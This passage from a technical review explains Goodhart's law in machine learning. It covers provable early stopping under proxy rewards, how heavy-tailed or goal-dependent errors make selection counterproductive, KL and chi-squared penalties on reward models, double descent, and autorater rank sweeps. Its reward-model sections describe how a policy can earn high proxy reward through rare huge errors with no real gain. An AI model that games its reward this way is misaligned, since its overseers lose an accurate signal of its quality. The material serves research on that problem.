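The theorem is a worst-case result, so it gives little information about ordinary losses. In a small example built to show the failure, the system that followed the proxy earned 0.21, while every method that took the ranker into account earned 0.85. The gap was much smaller across four broader sets of simulations, where the proxy system averaged 0.677 and the best alternative averaged 0.722. Chapagain also notes that the theorem applies only to surrogates that order the shortlists without regard to what the ranker can do with them.

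### A provable time to stop

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which early stopping provably prevents a decline in the true reward.

The argument is geometric. It represents a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The policy's return is the sum of each frequency times its reward, so a reward function is a direction in the space of frequencies, and the return rises as the frequencies move in that direction. The frequencies of all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces.

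Training on a proxy reward first moves the policy straight in the proxy's direction. If the true reward lies less than 90° from the proxy, the true return rises too. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and has to turn and continue along it. If the new direction is more than 90° from the true reward, the true return falls while the proxy return is still rising.

Suppose the builder knows that the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward is at most θ. The rule is to stop training when the proxy gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the gain in the proxy's own direction. If θ is 30°, the threshold is 0.5 times that gain. Along a face at 45° to the proxy, the gain is cos 45° = 0.71 times as large, and training continues because the true reward is at most 75° from the path. Along a face at 70°, it is 0.34 times as large, and training stops because the true reward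 could be 100° from the path, in which case continuing would lower it.

If the proxy gain per unit of distance only declines during training, this stopping point also has the best worst-case return on the path. Without that condition, the rule may stop at a point with a lower worst-case return, but it still prevents the return from falling. The rule doesn't guarantee this if the builder has underestimated θ.

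Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated worlds with random rewards. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, and the rule prevented the fall in every one. But it also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind of world. This is because it stops as soon as any reward within θ of the proxy could fall, even if most would keep rising.

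Unlike ordinary early stopping, this rule requires knowing θ, which is a property of the primary measure. The builder might estimate θ from a limited number of expert judgments.

### How the tail of the error decides

Other theoretical work starts from the distribution of the proxy's errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the proxy as *M* = *G* + ξ, where *G* is the goal and ξ is an error independent of *G*, and study what happens to *G* as they select a smaller and smaller fraction of candidates with the highest *M*.

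| Goal | Error | Effect of stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps rising, but its correlation with the measure slowly fades |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The goal rises and then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to its average without selection |
| Power law | Power law with a much thinner tail | The measure becomes an excellent guide |
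| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | The measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top candidates |

In a power law, the chance of a value above *x* falls as a power of *x*, such as 1/*x*³, so extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose a candidate's score is the goal plus an error, the goal is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the candidate scores 10. If the error has the same normal distribution, an even split of 5 and 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a goal of 0 and an error of 10. If the density of large errors instead falls as 1/*x*⁴, a goal of 0 and an error of 10 is about 17,000 times as likely as the even split. Very high scores then come almost entirely from large errors.

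A high overall correlation gives little protection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with heavy-tailed errors and a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates can be counterproductive. To select the top 1% safely, the correlation would have to be about 0.99995.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends the analysis to the drift penalty used with reward models. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets the optimal policy reach any true value. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no drift and no gain in true value.

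A policy can raise the average error substantially with little Kullback–Leibler divergence by producing enormous errors very rarely. Suppose errors above *t* have a chance of 1/*t*³, and a policy raises this chance to 10/*t*. The average error then rises by at least about 10, but the divergence is only about 0.15 when *t* = 1,000 and 0.0003 when *t* = 1,000,000. With normally distributed errors, raising the average by 10 standard deviations would require a divergence of at least 50. The theorem shows that the bad policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues think that training often would not find them.

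A different penalty closes this loophole. The *chi-squared divergence* is the average, under the starting policy, of the squared relative change in each outcome's probability. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the rise in average error is at most

σ √χ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the error under the starting policy and χ² is the divergence. In the two cases above, χ² is about 100,000 and 100 million, so a limit on it would rule out both. But it would also rule out many good policies. Raising an excellent answer from a chance of one in a million to one half gives a χ² of 250,000, compared with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 6.

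### When the error depends on the goal

Independence is the weakest assumption in these results. A reward model that overrates long answers makes its largest errors on them, and those answers may be unusually bad.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which extreme selection stops raising the true value, even though the errors are light-tailed, because the error depends on the true value. The true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling candidates with large errors, because such errors are more common than equally high true values. The paper gives the limit of the true value under extreme selection as 0, but it is 1, because selection still favours the upper end of the middling range. Either way, the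 true value would have grown without limit if every candidate had the same error distribution, so making the proxy more accurate for the best and worst candidates has made it worse for selection.

When the error depends on the goal, stricter selection can even make the goal fall without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where this happens although the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal. In their case, the error's tail is thickest where the goal is lowest, so extremely high scores come from candidates with very low goal values.

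Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, allow the goal and the error to be correlated normal variables. If *a* and *b* are their variances and *c* is their covariance, the average goal among candidates scoring above a high threshold *m* is about

*m* (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

If the goal and the error are jointly normal, the expected goal keeps rising with the measure whenever the goal varies more than the error. It can fall only if *a* + *c*, the covariance between the measure and the goal, is negative, and then it falls from the start. Jointly normal variables therefore cannot produce a rise followed by a fall.

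In the second case, the goal has an exponential distribution and large errors tend to occur when the goal is small. Selection drives the goal to zero, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. Raising the threshold tenfold divides the goal by 100 in one version and by 10,000 in another with a lighter tail. This reverses the lesson from independent errors, so a builder needs to know more than the error's tail.

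Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models. On text from a chatbot, the larger model's rewards looked roughly normally distributed. They searched for high-scoring strings of tokens, but using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only 0.026, for a divergence of about 13. Yet Gao and colleagues had seen the true reward of their language models decline under optimisation. If their reward models were also light-tailed, the decline probably happened because the reward models' errors depended on the quality of the answers.

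### More capacity as a cure

One machine-learning researcher has proposed a "strong version of Goodhart's law", in which optimising a measure effectively enough makes the thing it stands for worse. The researcher uses overfitting as the model case and recommends the same remedies, including penalties, added noise and early stopping, as well as either severely restricting capacity or greatly increasing it.

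A small demonstration of double descent supports the last pair. Three models learn from the same ten data points. The model with 4 parameters passes smoothly near the points. The one with 10 fits every point exactly but overfits, like a polynomial with ten coefficients fitted to ten measurements. The one with 10,000 also fits every point exactly, yet stays smooth. Ten parameters generally allow only one exact fit, however contorted, while 10,000 allow infinitely many, and ordinary training methods tend to find one with small weights.

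The demonstration covers only surrogate overfitting. The models are trained on ten points and tested on new points from the same curve, so the measure and the goal differ only by sampling. For objective mismatch, extra capacity has no consistent effect. It fixed the hinge-loss example but would not help a recommender that follows the wrong retrieval score, and larger codebooks made image generators with small training budgets worse. For exploitation, a more accurate first stage may leave fewer errors to find, but a more capable second stage searches more thoroughly for those that remain.

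The claim that optimizing a proxy eventually makes the true goal worse is also too strong as a universal law. When the errors are independent and normal, the true goal keeps improving, and in Karwowski and colleagues' simulations it declined in about a fifth of cases. The researcher's examples from outside machine learning, such as schools that teach to the test, mostly involve a measure that leaves something out. For these cases, the researcher rejects the high-capacity remedy, calling it a terrible idea to make institutions better at pursuing the wrong goals.

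### A sweep over rank

Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, directly varied the capacity of a first stage and measured both stages. They wanted to predict how people would rate the output of generative models on individual prompts. Human ratings are scarce, but language models used as judges, called *autoraters*, can supply any number of cheaper ratings.

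Their model describes the ability of system *i* on prompt *j*, as rater *k* sees it, by

Ψ_ijk = Σ Θ_ir A_jr Γ_kr

The sum runs over *R* hidden skills, and *R*, called the *rank*, sets the capacity. Θ records how strong each system is in each skill, A records how much each prompt requires it, and Γ records how much weight each rater gives it. The first stage fits all three tables to the autoraters' scores. The second stage freezes Θ and A and uses human ratings to learn only the weight people give each skill and the cut-off points of their rating scale.

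As the rank grew, the first-stage loss fell, and then the model began to overfit. The loss on human ratings followed the first-stage loss only up to a point. Maia Polo and colleagues chose a rank of 10, which worked reasonably well on all three of their benchmarks (one image, two text).

The sweep cannot show which failure made the two losses diverge. Some of the gap is first-stage overfitting. Some may be mismatch, if the extra skills describe qualities that affect autoraters' ratings but not people's. Higher rank also gives the second stage more parameters to fit to the same few human ratings, so it may overfit as well. Because the builders tune the rank on a validation set of human ratings, they can choose a good value without knowing the cause.

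### Tuning capacity on the primary measure

Choosing capacity by the primary measure can detect all three failures because it compares the candidates on the result people want. However, it cannot produce a good model if none of the candidates is good. In the hinge-loss example, suppose the builder can use only the two classes of straight lines. Both classes contain a line that is wrong 10% of the time, but training on the surrogate does not find it, so the builder would end up choosing the model that is wrong 45% of the time. To reach the better line, the builder would have to train on the primary measure or something closer to it.

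The comparison also needs primary data, which is usually the scarcest kind. If each of 20 candidates gets 500 independent human judgments, the bound from the hyperparameter search puts all 20 measured error rates within about 8 percentage points of their true values, with 95% confidence. With 50,000 judgments per candidate, the margin is 0.8 points. Testing the candidates on the same cases makes comparisons less noisy than these margins suggest, but a long search can still overfit.

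In the study of autoraters, a higher rank also widens the confidence intervals around each system's estimated ability, so Maia Polo and colleagues advise weighing accuracy against certainty. They also tried adjusting every parameter to the human ratings at the end, which is close to joint training. This improved predictions when there were several human ratings per prompt, but it made the standard confidence intervals invalid. They recommend against this adjustment when human ratings of individual prompts are very sparse.

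A builder also has to repeat the exercise when the second stage changes, as with image codebooks and reward models.

Sometimes the only evidence about the primary measure is a log of what an older system did. Chapagain measures how far a new recommender departs from such a log using the *support burden B*. To compute *B*, divide the new system's probability of making each logged choice by the old system's, square the ratios, and average them. If rewards are between 0 and 1, a simple estimate from *n* records has a variance of at most *B*/*n*. With a burden of 40 and 10,000 records, the standard error is at most about 0.06.

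In a test that reconstructed such logs from film ratings, the policies with the highest estimated value made roughly 65% of their choices where the logs had no coverage. Their burden was in the hundreds of millions, so the bound gave no useful guarantee. With a penalty on burden, the method chose a policy with a burden of about 40 and an estimated value of 0.831 instead of 0.888.
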